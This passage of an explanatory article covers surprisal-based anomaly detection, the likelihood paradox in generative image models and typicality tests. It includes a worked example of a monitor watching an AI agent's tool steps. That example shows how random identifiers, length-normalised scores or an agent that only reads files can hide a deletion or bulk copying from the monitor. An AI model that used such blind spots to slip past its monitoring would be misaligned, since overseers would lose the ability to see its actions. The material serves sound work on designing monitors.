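# Separating Irreducible Randomness from Genuine Surprise in Safety Monitoring

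## What a probability-based monitor measures

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that do not fit the rest of a body of data. Banks use it on card payments, factories on sensor readings, and security teams on network logs. AI developers also use it to check the inputs that reach a model and to monitor what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) does with its access. It appeals to all of them largely because nobody can list in advance every way a system might fail or be attacked, but records of normal operation are plentiful and a monitor can learn from those records alone.

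Many such monitors use a statistical model that learns from normal data which cases occur and how often. The model gives each new case a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm if that probability is too low. But normal operation is full of improbable events. A busy server issues thousands of identifiers a day, almost all of them new, and a model that estimated their probabilities correctly would rate every one as extremely unlikely.

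Statisticians have no agreed definition of an anomaly. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies with density estimates, gives two older definitions. Hawkins (1980) defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Barnett and Lewis (1978) defined it as one that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data. The paper then adopts a formal rule based on an observation's probability under a fitted distribution. A monitor's owner usually cares about whether a different mechanism produced an observation, as in Hawkins's definition, but can compute only how probable the observation is.

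### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The usual score is the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of independent events add up. A long record with many small unpredictable parts therefore gets a high total even if no part is odd.

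Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, turn this score into a complete procedure. They fit a model to the data, compute the surprisal of each observation, and calculate the probability of a surprisal at least that large. They flag the observation if this probability is at or below a chosen threshold α. When every observation is normal, the monitor flags a share α of them, which is the false positive rate. For example, ten alarms on 1,000 normal days make a rate of 1%. For data that follow a bell curve, the procedure reduces to testing how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. It improves on this test when the data fall into clusters, because a value in the empty gap between two clusters can be anomalous even if it is close to the overall average.

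Entropy is the average surprisal of a source under its true distribution, or the amount of surprise that is normal for that source. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, because heads carries only 0.15 bits of surprisal and tails, which carries 3.32 bits, is rare.

Now suppose that a monitor's model treats a coin as fair, and somebody swaps in the nine-in-ten coin. Every toss still costs exactly 1 bit under the model. Of that bit, 0.47 is the new coin's own entropy. The remaining 0.53 is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the average extra surprisal incurred by predicting one distribution with the model of another. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, build their analysis on the general identity, which holds for any source Q and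 any model P:

average surprisal of Q under P = entropy of Q + KL divergence from Q to P

The monitor measures only the sum of the two terms. A fair coin scores 1 + 0 and the biased coin 0.47 + 0.53, so the average score is 1 for both. The entropy in the formula is that of the incoming data, which may be more or less random than the training data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use this to explain why image models can rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones.

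### Uncertainty that learning can and cannot remove

Research on curiosity in learning agents ran into the same mixture. Rewarding an agent for observations it predicts badly can make it explore, but the agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static because its prediction error there never falls. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain this failure as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned and shrinks with more data, while irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the source itself and remains however much the model learns.

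Irreducible randomness and a pattern the model has not yet learned can produce the same surprisal, so a single score is not enough to tell them apart. For example, a model with no training on a certain office's logs might spread its probability evenly over all 32-bit numbers. The office's project number, which is the same in every record, then has a surprisal of 32 bits at first, but this falls close to zero once the model has learned from enough records. A fresh random identifier of the same length has a surprisal of 32 bits on the first day and still does on the thousandth. In the identity above, the entropy is the irreducible part of the average surprisal on normal data, and the KL divergence between the true source and the model is the part that further learning could remove.

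### Probability and density

The probability of any exact value of a continuous measurement is zero, so models give a density instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. A sensor whose readings spread evenly over half a metre has a density of 2 per metre, or 0.02 per centimetre. Minus the base-2 logarithm of the density is then −1 bit if the unit is metres and 5.64 bits if it is centimetres. This alone does little harm, because changing the unit shifts every score equally and does not change their ranking.

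Other changes of description alter the ranking. Suppose a machine cuct square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Recorded by side, all tiles have the same density. Recorded by area, a tile with a side of 10 centimetres has a density of 5 and a tile with a side of 1 metre has a density of 0.5, so the larger tile now looks ten times as unusual. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses the general rule that the density in new coordinates is the old density divided by the factor by which the change stretches space at that point. A ranking by density therefore depends on the chosen coordinates, even when the model matches the data perfectly. Discrete symbols such as bytes, words or tool names don't have this problem, because renaming a symbol doesn't change its probability.

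### Three situations that the word "random" blurs

Some noise is expected. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for following one transaction through many servers, gives each trace a 16-byte identifier. If software draws all 16 bytes at random, every identifier has a surprisal of 128 bits even in healthy traffic, so a monitor should let these identifiers through.

Noise can also appear where it doesn't belong, such as a frame of static among photographs. Static in which each grey pixel takes one of 256 values at random has an entropy of 8 bits per pixel, so by the identity above, no model can give it an average surprisal below 8 bits per pixel. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble one another, so a good model of photographs needs far fewer bits for them. Static therefore scores high and sets off the alarm, as it should, but most of its score comes from unpredictability, as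 with the harmless identifier.

A probability-based monitor can miss a pattern that appears where there should be noise. AMD (2025) confirmed a bug in its "Zen 5" processors that made the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the built-in random number instruction, but not the 64-bit form, liable to return 0 far too often while signalling success. Programs that relied on the affected forms risked using values that were not random enough, and one of AMD's suggested workarounds was to treat a zero as a failure and try again. Yet a model of uniform 32-bit numbers gives zero the same surprisal as any other value, 32 bits. Similarly, under a uniform model, an all-zero identifier is exactly as probable as any particular identifier that looks random. *Trace Context* therefore defines an all-zero identifier as invalid and requires software that receives one to ignore the header that carried it.

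Engineers who build hardware sources of randomness test for such patterns directly. NIST's *SP 800-90B*, the US standards institute's recommendation on these sources, includes a Repetition Count Test to detect a source stuck on one value. The test uses the source's min-entropy H, the surprisal of its most likely output. A healthy source produces n identical outputs in a row with probability at most 2^(−H(n−1)). The designer picks an acceptable false positive probability α, and the test raises an error after C = 1 + ⌈(−log₂ α)/H⌉ identical outputs in a row. With α at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, a source with 1 bit of min-entropy per output triggers an error at the 21st identical output. For uniform 32-bit numbers, C is 2, so a single immediate repeat triggers an error. The test works because its designer chose the pattern beforehand. It measures how probable a repeat of any value is, whereas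 a surprisal monitor measures only how probable the exact sequence was.

Only the first of these situations should pass. A monitor that flags high surprisal stops the static, but at any threshold it either lets both healthy and all-zero identifiers through or stops them both.

### An agent's steps as a running example

An example that can be computed by hand shows how these errors combine. At each step, an agent chooses one tool: it reads a file with probability 0.899, writes one with probability 0.1, or deletes one with probability 0.001. The step also carries k identifiers, each a 32-bit number drawn uniformly at random. The step's format fixes k in advance, so k adds no surprisal. The monitor's model has learned all of these probabilities exactly, so none of the results below are due to poor fit.

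The surprisal of a step is −log₂ of the tool's probability, plus 32 bits for each identifier. Three steps matter in particular.

| Step | Content | Bits from the tool | Bits from identifiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read, three fresh identifiers | 0.15 | 96 | 96.15 |
| B | delete, no identifiers | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 |
| C | read, three all-zero identifiers | 0.15 | 96 | 96.15 |

Step A is routine and harmless, step B is rare and possibly destructive, and step C points to a broken or tampered generator. Raw surprisal is about 86 bits higher for A than for B, and it does not distinguish A from C. If a tenth of normal steps carry three identifiers, any threshold low enough to catch B also flags that tenth, so the false positive rate is at least 10%.

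Random identifiers also obscure lasting changes in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent starts deleting in one step out of ten, a hundredfold increase, and reads correspondingly less. The average surprisal of its tool choice rises from 0.48 to 1.45 bits. Slightly more than half of the rise, 0.53 bits, is KL divergence, and the rest comes from the agent's choices becoming more varied. By comparison, one additional identifier in the format adds 32 bits.

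Many monitors divide the total by the length of the record, but this can hide a deletion when the record also contains identifiers. If each identifier is written as eight hexadecimal digits and the tool name counts as one symbol, a lone delete averages 9.97 bits per symbol. A delete with three identifiers averages 4.24, barely above the 3.85 of the harmless step A. Subtracting the 96 bits expected for the format works better. It puts B above A, but still doesn't separate A from C.

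### A monitor of this kind at work

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits a probability-based detector of employees who misuse their access, using simulated workplace logs with scripted incidents. Each worker's logs for a day are turned into a text, and a language model learns to predict such texts by training on those of workers with no recorded misuse. The day's score is the mean surprisal of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Angdembay lists three reasons why a day can score high: it is out of character for that worker, the worker is unlike the people in the training data, or some log entries are hard to predict. An analyst cannot tell from the score alone which reason applies.

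The audit measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two abnormal days score 5 and 9 and three normal days score 2, 4 and 7, the abnormal day scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. In the running example, steps like C always tie with steps like A, which counts as 0.5. With every field of the text included, Angdembay's detector reached 0.663. When the score counted only the profile fields, such as calendar entries, position in the organisation and simulated personality traits, it fell to 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. Counting only the record of what the worker did raised it to 0.843. The model and its predictions were identical in all three cases, but the profile fields had been adding surprisal that had little to do with misuse.

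Most of the pairs behind those figures compare one worker's incident day with another worker's normal day. Comparing each insider's incident days with the same person's normal days gave a similar improvement, from 0.684 to 0.851, and rankings improved for 58 of the 70 insiders. Angdembay claims only better ranking, not better detection at a working threshold. AUROC does not reflect how rare the bad cases are, and in monitoring they are usually very rare.

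### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

Suppose one case in 100,000 is bad and a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 cases, it flags about 1,000 of the 99,999 normal ones. Even if it also catches the bad case, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one.

People tend to overlook this arithmetic, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In Axelsson's example, a small installation writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches all of these records and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. The false positive rate has to fall to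 about 1 in 100,000 before two in three alarms are genuine. Sensitivity matters much less. At that lower false positive rate, 58% of alarms are still genuine when the detector catches only 70% of the intrusive records. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change considerably.

Two decades later, the field had made little progress. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) took a typical published rate, false alarms on 0.37% of network packets, and applied it to an organisation receiving 2.5 terabytes a day. That produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can handle 12 alarms an hour, every shift needs nearly 37,000 analysts. Counting by packet gives the harshest estimate, and Erbacher grants that monitoring whole sessions is less of a problem. Erbacher also says nobody has validated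 the claim, made by defenders of such detectors, that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse the legitimate tools already on a machine. It produced many more false positives than its developers expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate of attacks. The detector learned from labelled examples and did not score surprisal, so the base-rate problem affects both kinds of detector. The developers also warned against tuning a model to raise fewer false alarms, since this risks making it miss more attacks.

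Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of normal data. Hyndman and Frazier suggest reading the threshold off the observed surprisals only if at least ten observations are expected to fall beyond it. For a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, that means at least a million normal cases. With fewer, they fit a curve to the largest surprisals and extrapolate from it. Reading the threshold off the data can work even with a fair amount of error in the model, provided the model ranks the most surprising cases in roughly the right order. But estimates of a distribution are least reliable where data are sparse, which is where anomalies lie.

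## Why generative models can find unfamiliar data more likely

A monitor that flags improbable inputs works only if unfamiliar inputs are improbable under its model. In experiments from 2018, several image models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures from a source they had not been trained on than to pictures from their own training data. A stricter threshold cannot fix this, because it would tend to flag familiar pictures before unfamiliar ones.

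### The argument from low density

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of flagging improbable inputs to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, among others. A neural network classifier can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. The proposed safeguard is a second model that learns the distribution of the inputs. If an input has a low density under this model, the system declines to classify it.

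The argument assumes that the model fits normal data well, so its density is close to the true one, and that novel inputs fall where the true density is low. Low density should therefore mark novelty. Total probability always equals one, which seemed to help because training that raises the density of normal data has to lower it somewhere else.

But the conclusion is that novel inputs must have a lower density than normal ones, and neither premise establishes how high the density of normal inputs is. If normal inputs vary a great deal, each one may also have a very low density.

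### The experiments of 2018

By 2018, generative models, which learn the distribution of their data, could produce realistic pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues worked mostly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow reversibly transforms an image into a code, a list of as many numbers as the image has. Training adjusts the transformation until the codes of the training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian, in which each number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image's density is the Gaussian density of its code multiplied by the factor by which the transformation stretches space around that image.

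They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used the first model to score handwritten digits (MNIST) and the second to score photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the average surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by the number of values in it (784 for a clothing picture and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph). A lower figure means the model assigns the images a higher likelihood.

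| Images scored | Glow trained on clothing | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| New images from the same source | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Unfamiliar images (digits; house numbers) | 1.833 | 2.389 |
| A single uniform shade | 0.339 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

House numbers had a surprisal about 1.1 bits per dimension lower than new CIFAR-10 photographs, or roughly 3,300 bits per image. The scores of individual images showed that the whole set of house numbers had shifted, not just a few odd pictures. The most likely input was a blank image.

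Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how badly this hurts detection. With surprisal as the score, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of only 0.055 against house numbers, meaning that the house number had lower surprisal than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 19 of 20 pairs. When the datasets were swapped, detection worked well, and a Glow trained on house numbers reached an AUROC of 0.991 against CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 model scored 0.529 against photographs of celebrities' faces, which is close to guessing.

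Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The reversal also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in variational autoencoders, which can only approximate an image's likelihood (the probability or density the model gives it). It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have avoided it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. A flow with the same stretching factor for every image still gave house numbers higher likelihoods, even though the stretching factor had accounted for their whole advantage when it could vary.

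Their explanation was that the two sets have similar average images, but house numbers vary less around that average. They approximated the log-likelihood near the shared average and showed that, in flows with a constant stretching factor, the set with the smaller variance should be more likely whatever the flow's parameters. They called the approximation crude, but it correctly predicted that fading images towards mid-grey would raise their likelihood.

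### How entropy can outweigh divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a more general explanation, based on the identity in the previous section. The derivation takes one step. Let q(x) be the true density of the incoming source Q and m(x) the density under the model M. For any input x,

−log m(x) = log [q(x) / m(x)] − log q(x)

Averaged over inputs from Q, the left side is the average surprisal under the model. The first term on the right becomes the KL divergence from Q to M, and the second becomes the entropy of Q. The same holds for the normal source P. Unfamiliar data are therefore more likely on average whenever

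KL(Q‖M) + H(Q) < KL(P‖M) + H(P)

where H stands for entropy. Even if the model matches P perfectly, the order reverses when the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than the divergence from Q to P.

This also explains the one-way effect. With perfect models, a reversal requires the training source to have the higher entropy, so it cannot happen in both directions. For example, if the agent from the previous section starts doing nothing but reading files, perhaps to copy them all, the average surprisal of its tool choices falls from 0.48 to 0.15 bits, the lowest value possible.

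The 2018 results give a lower bound on the mismatch included in the total score. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow model on house numbers. It needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new images of house numbers, so by the identity the entropy of house numbers is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389, so the divergence from house numbers to that model is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. Even with this mismatch included, the total score for house numbers is lower than the score for normal photographs.

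Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred the order of the entropies from how complex the datasets look. They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate for images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer support. In that paper, a flow trained on images of clothing rated its own generated images as clearly less likely than handwritten digits. Poor fit cannot be the reason, because a model has no divergence from its own distribution. The average surprisal of the flow's samples is therefore exactly the entropy of its distribution, which must exceed the entropy of the digits plus the digits' divergence from that distribution.

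So far this concerns averages, and a monitor judges single inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bridge the gap with Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Let Z be the surprisal of a random normal input minus that of a random unfamiliar one, with mean μ and variance σ². A positive Z means that the pair is in the wrong order. If μ is positive, Z can only reach zero by falling μ/σ standard deviations below its mean, so

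P(Z > 0) ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

If the average gap is large compared with the spread of the scores, almost every pair comes out in the wrong order.

### A worked example in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the same number as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the model matches this distribution exactly. The unfamiliar source Q is a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. Surprisal is measured here with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

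| Quantity | Formula per dimension | Nats per dimension | Nats in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of normal data minus entropy of Q | ln 2 | 0.693 | 2,129 |
| KL divergence from Q to the model | ½(0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) | 0.318 | 977 |
| Average surprisal of normal data minus that of Q | difference of the two rows above | 0.375 | 1,152 |

With a divergence of 977 nats, anyone who knew both distributions could almost always tell which one a sample came from. Yet the model gives samples from Q a log-likelihood that is, on average, 1,152 nats higher than it gives its own samples.

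The surprisal has a variance of 1,536 for normal inputs and 96 for inputs from Q, so σ² is 1,632. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 99.88% of pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is at most 0.0012. The true value is far closer to zero, since the average gap is more than 28 standard deviations.

The density of a Gaussian is highest at its centre and falls with distance. Normal samples lie about 55 units from the centre and samples from Q about 28, so the samples from Q get higher density. Normal samples almost never land near the centre because there is so little volume there in 3,072 dimensions. The centre, like the blank images in the experiments, has the highest density of all but almost no chance of occurring. Typicality tests, the subject of the next section, therefore check whether an input's surprisal is close to the normal amount.

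Q's narrower spread is enough to put the AUROC below 0.5 even in one dimension, and adding dimensions pushes it towards zero, which would be a complete reversal. With the same two standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.30 in one dimension, 0.20 in two and 0.02 in ten.

### Why the model fits unfamiliar images so well

The identity holds whatever the model has learned, so it doesn't explain why the divergence is small enough for a difference in entropy to outweigh it. If the CIFAR-10 model had given images of house numbers almost no density, the divergence would have been very large and the monitor would have flagged them. The same model gave random pixels nearly 16 bits per dimension, so it does give some unfamiliar images a very low density.

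Kirichenko and colleagues found a mechanism in how flows process images. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the others. A larger scale raises the likelihood, but it also magnifies whatever remains of the pixels after the shift, and large values are improbable under the Gaussian. A large scale therefore gives a higher likelihood overall only if the shift nearly cancels the pixels, which requires predicting them accurately. In many layers the unchanged and changed pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so each changed pixel can be predicted well from its neighbours in almost any picture with smooth areas. A flow trained only on clothing could predict the changed pixels in handwritten digits.

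A model can also predict unfamiliar images well without relying on neighbouring pixels. When Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict one half of the image from the other, the first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reconstructed even unfamiliar digits almost perfectly. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it.

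They then tested the explanation by blocking these shortcuts, in one experiment by putting a narrow bottleneck into the networks that compute the shift and scale. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, with no change in its likelihood for clothing. For a flow trained on celebrities' faces, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but house numbers remained slightly more likely than faces.

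Changing the input had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from an image-recognition network, 1,792 per picture, rather than on raw pixels. The AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, and came close to 1 for flows trained on faces or house numbers. There were still more than half as many features as pixel values, so the lower dimension is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

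The design of the flow also matters. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports a score of 0.88 for ResFlow, a different type of flow, on clothing against digits, where Glow had scored 0.13. The comparison is inexact because Kim and Yoon resized the images and copied the grey values into three colour channels. But the clothing pictures were presumably still more varied than the digits, so the improvement probably came from a larger divergence. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, ResFlow did as badly as the others, at 0.03.

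Flows can still separate the datasets when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it separated the two cleanly. The separation didn't generalize, though. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

Ordinary training does not push a flow toward such a solution. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density exists that equals the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on any finite list of other images. So the fixed total of probability is a much weaker constraint than the old argument implies. The architecture and the training procedure determine which images outside the training data receive a high density.

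### Is the reversal an error?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to errors in the model's density estimates. Nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a picture of a house number, however many pictures it supplied. If it cannot produce one, then the CIFAR-10 and house-number sources have disjoint supports, meaning that the sets of inputs they can produce do not overlap. The true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 source would then be zero, and any model that gives it a high density is wrong.

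A model can be wrong in this way and still generate good pictures. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely normal outcomes and a small set of impossible ones, say 100. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of its probability onto the impossible outcomes, it gives each of them a higher probability than any normal outcome, while its average surprisal on normal data rises by only 0.0001 nats. If it moves one hundredth instead, each impossible outcome becomes about 100 times as likely as a normal one, and average surprisal rises by only 0.01 nats. Tests of fit on normal data would hardly detect the error, and 99 of every 100 samples would look right.

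For images, the corresponding condition is that the unfamiliar set takes up much less space than the normal one. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one.

Kamkari and colleagues describe the same possibility in terms of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary around a given point. A circle drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the paper has two dimensions. They consider a three-dimensional model that puts nearly all its probability on a flat disc, representing normal data, and a tiny share δ on a distant needle. The disc is σ wide and ε thick, and the needle is σ long and ε thick in both other directions. The density at the centre of the needle is then about δσ/ε times that at the centre of the disc. If the needle has a millionth of the probability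 and σ is ten million times ε, the needle's density is ten times the disc's, yet only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

This explains how a model can assign such high density to images of house numbers and almost never generate one. It also gives a second reason for the one-way effect. If the unfamiliar data vary in more directions than the normal data, they fill more space, so a model could give them high density only by giving them a large share of its probability. It would then generate such images, which models don't do in practice.

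Kamkari and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. They report that it matches or beats the best methods built on the same models. These include diffusion models, which are behind many current image generators and also show the reversal. The results suggest that the missing information is present in the model, though the detector's success does not prove the explanation behind it.

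Most of these explanations are compatible. A region with small volume can have high density and still produce few samples, but on its own this would make it a strange coincidence that the high density falls on images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the mechanism Kirichenko and colleagues found, in which local prediction favours smooth images of every kind. They suspect something similar happens in models other than flows. Estimation error is also compatible with the others if it is systematic. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glows, the gap barely changed, although averaging should have shrunk any errors that differed between models.

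The disagreement is about how a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would rate house numbers. If the source of CIFAR-10 could produce house numbers, even rarely, a perfect model might rate them as more likely because of entropy alone, and the second premise of the old argument would be wrong. If the source could not produce them, a perfect model would give them zero density and catch every one, so the first premise would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that disjoint supports would make the divergence from house numbers to a perfect model infinite, and that the finite scores seen in practice suggest poor fit may play a part. Whichever premise is wrong, the models that people can train produce the reversal.

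### What happens when noise is added

If low entropy makes unfamiliar images look likely, raising their entropy should undo the effect. Kim and Yoon tested this on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, adding Gaussian noise only to the house numbers. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A standard deviation of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image.

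The result fits the entropy explanation, but it does not separate entropy from other possible causes. Kim and Yoon prove a lower bound on the average gap between normal and noisy unfamiliar images, and this bound grows with the noise. The proof uses only the fact that the divergence of the unfamiliar images is never negative, so it doesn't show how noise changes that divergence. Noise also makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict from one another, so the mechanism described by Kirichenko and colleagues would produce the same outcome.

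A working monitor could not use this trick directly, because it requires knowing beforehand which images are unfamiliar. Kim and Yoon's method uses a pretrained recognition network to measure how similar each input is to stored normal images, and adds more noise to inputs that are less similar. When the task was to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the method raised ResFlow's AUROC from 0.03 to 0.99.

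Kim and Yoon also tried a version in which the flow receives only noise, never the image, and the similarity score sets the noise's strength. This version reached 0.994 on the same pair, and they conclude that entropy matters more than content in determining likelihood. The result shows that a flow's likelihood responds strongly to the amount of noise. But the similarity score alone reached 0.995, and it did at least as well as the noise-only version on all ten pairs of datasets. The information that sorted the images came from the recognition network, and the flow only measured the amount of noise set by that network's score.

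Kim and Yoon also checked whether the flow helps when the similarity scores are weak. They replaced those scores with random numbers that gave an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own, and adding the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, they tested only flows trained on house numbers, where plain likelihood already scored above 0.99 without any added noise.

### Why the reversal is rare in tables

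Many monitors read rows of a table, such as payments or sensor readings, and the old argument is much more reliable for this kind of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and fell below 0.5 only on a yeast dataset, where eight of the other detectors did too. The averages are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found the expected order in two physics datasets, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.88.

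The study also proposes a stricter definition of the reversal, which requires most other detectors to beat the flow by a clear margin. None of the 47 datasets meets it. This definition separates a fault of the flow from a task that is hard for every method, but it can miss a reversal if the other detectors also fail. The plain count of one dataset in 47 is therefore easier to interpret.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. Columns are also less closely related to each other than pixels are. The estimated intrinsic dimension is at most 2% of the number of pixel values in four standard image datasets, but between 39% and 81% of the number of columns in four of the tables. A flow trained on a table has no general rule like "a pixel resembles its neighbours" that would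 work equally well on unfamiliar rows.

To test the effect of dimension, they compressed images into fewer components before training the flow. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10, and tested against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the two datasets swapped, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Reducing the dimension weakened the separation in both directions, but the flow still tended to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-100 images, much as in the Gaussian example. Low dimension alone cannot explain why flows do well on tables. The anomalies in those tables must also tend to lie where normal rows are sparse, as the old argument assumed.

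## Typicality tests: comparing surprisal with its expected value

Blank images got the highest likelihood of any input in the 2018 experiments, yet the models never generated one. A monitor can catch such inputs if it flags surprisal that is too low as well as too high. The entropy gives the surprisal to expect from normal data, so the monitor can compare each input's surprisal with it.

### The surprise indices of Weaver and Good

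The mathematician Warren Weaver argued in 1948 that a rare event need not be a surprising one. When a lottery with a million equally likely tickets produces a winner, the winning number had a chance of one in a million, but so did every other number. Weaver therefore compared the probability of an outcome with the probability one would expect the outcome to have. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula for an outcome i with probability pᵢ:

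Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs. Outcome 1 occurs with probability p₁ and then contributes p₁ to the average, and likewise for the other outcomes. In the lottery, the index is 1 for every ticket, however many tickets there are. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs of a randomly chosen person. Nearly everybody has two, so the numerator is close to 1. The index is then about 1 for two legs and very high for any other number.

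Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* includes a 1956 paper on the index by the statistician I. J. Good, who also worked with a logarithmic form of it. This form replaces the ordinary average of the probabilities with their geometric average, which is 2^(−H) for a source with an entropy of H bits. The logarithm of the new ratio is

log₂ [2^(−H) / pᵢ] = −log₂ pᵢ − H

or surprisal minus entropy. The result is the excess surprisal. It is zero for every lottery ticket, positive for outcomes less probable than usual and negative for outcomes more probable than usual. Like surprisal itself, it adds up over independent events.

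### The typical set

Suppose somebody flips a coin 100 times, and each flip has a 0.9 probability of landing heads. The expected surprisal of the sequence is 46.9 bits, with a standard deviation of 9.5 bits. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits. That is 3.3 standard deviations below the expected value, so all heads is far more predictable than a typical sequence from this coin.

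Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a surprisal of 46.9 bits, exactly the expected value, and is about 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads. But about 17 trillion sequences have ten tails and only one has none, so ten tails turn up in 13% of runs and all heads in about one run in 38,000.

Information theorists describe this with the typical set. For N independent draws from a source with entropy H, it contains every sequence whose average surprisal lies within a small margin ε of the entropy:

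H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

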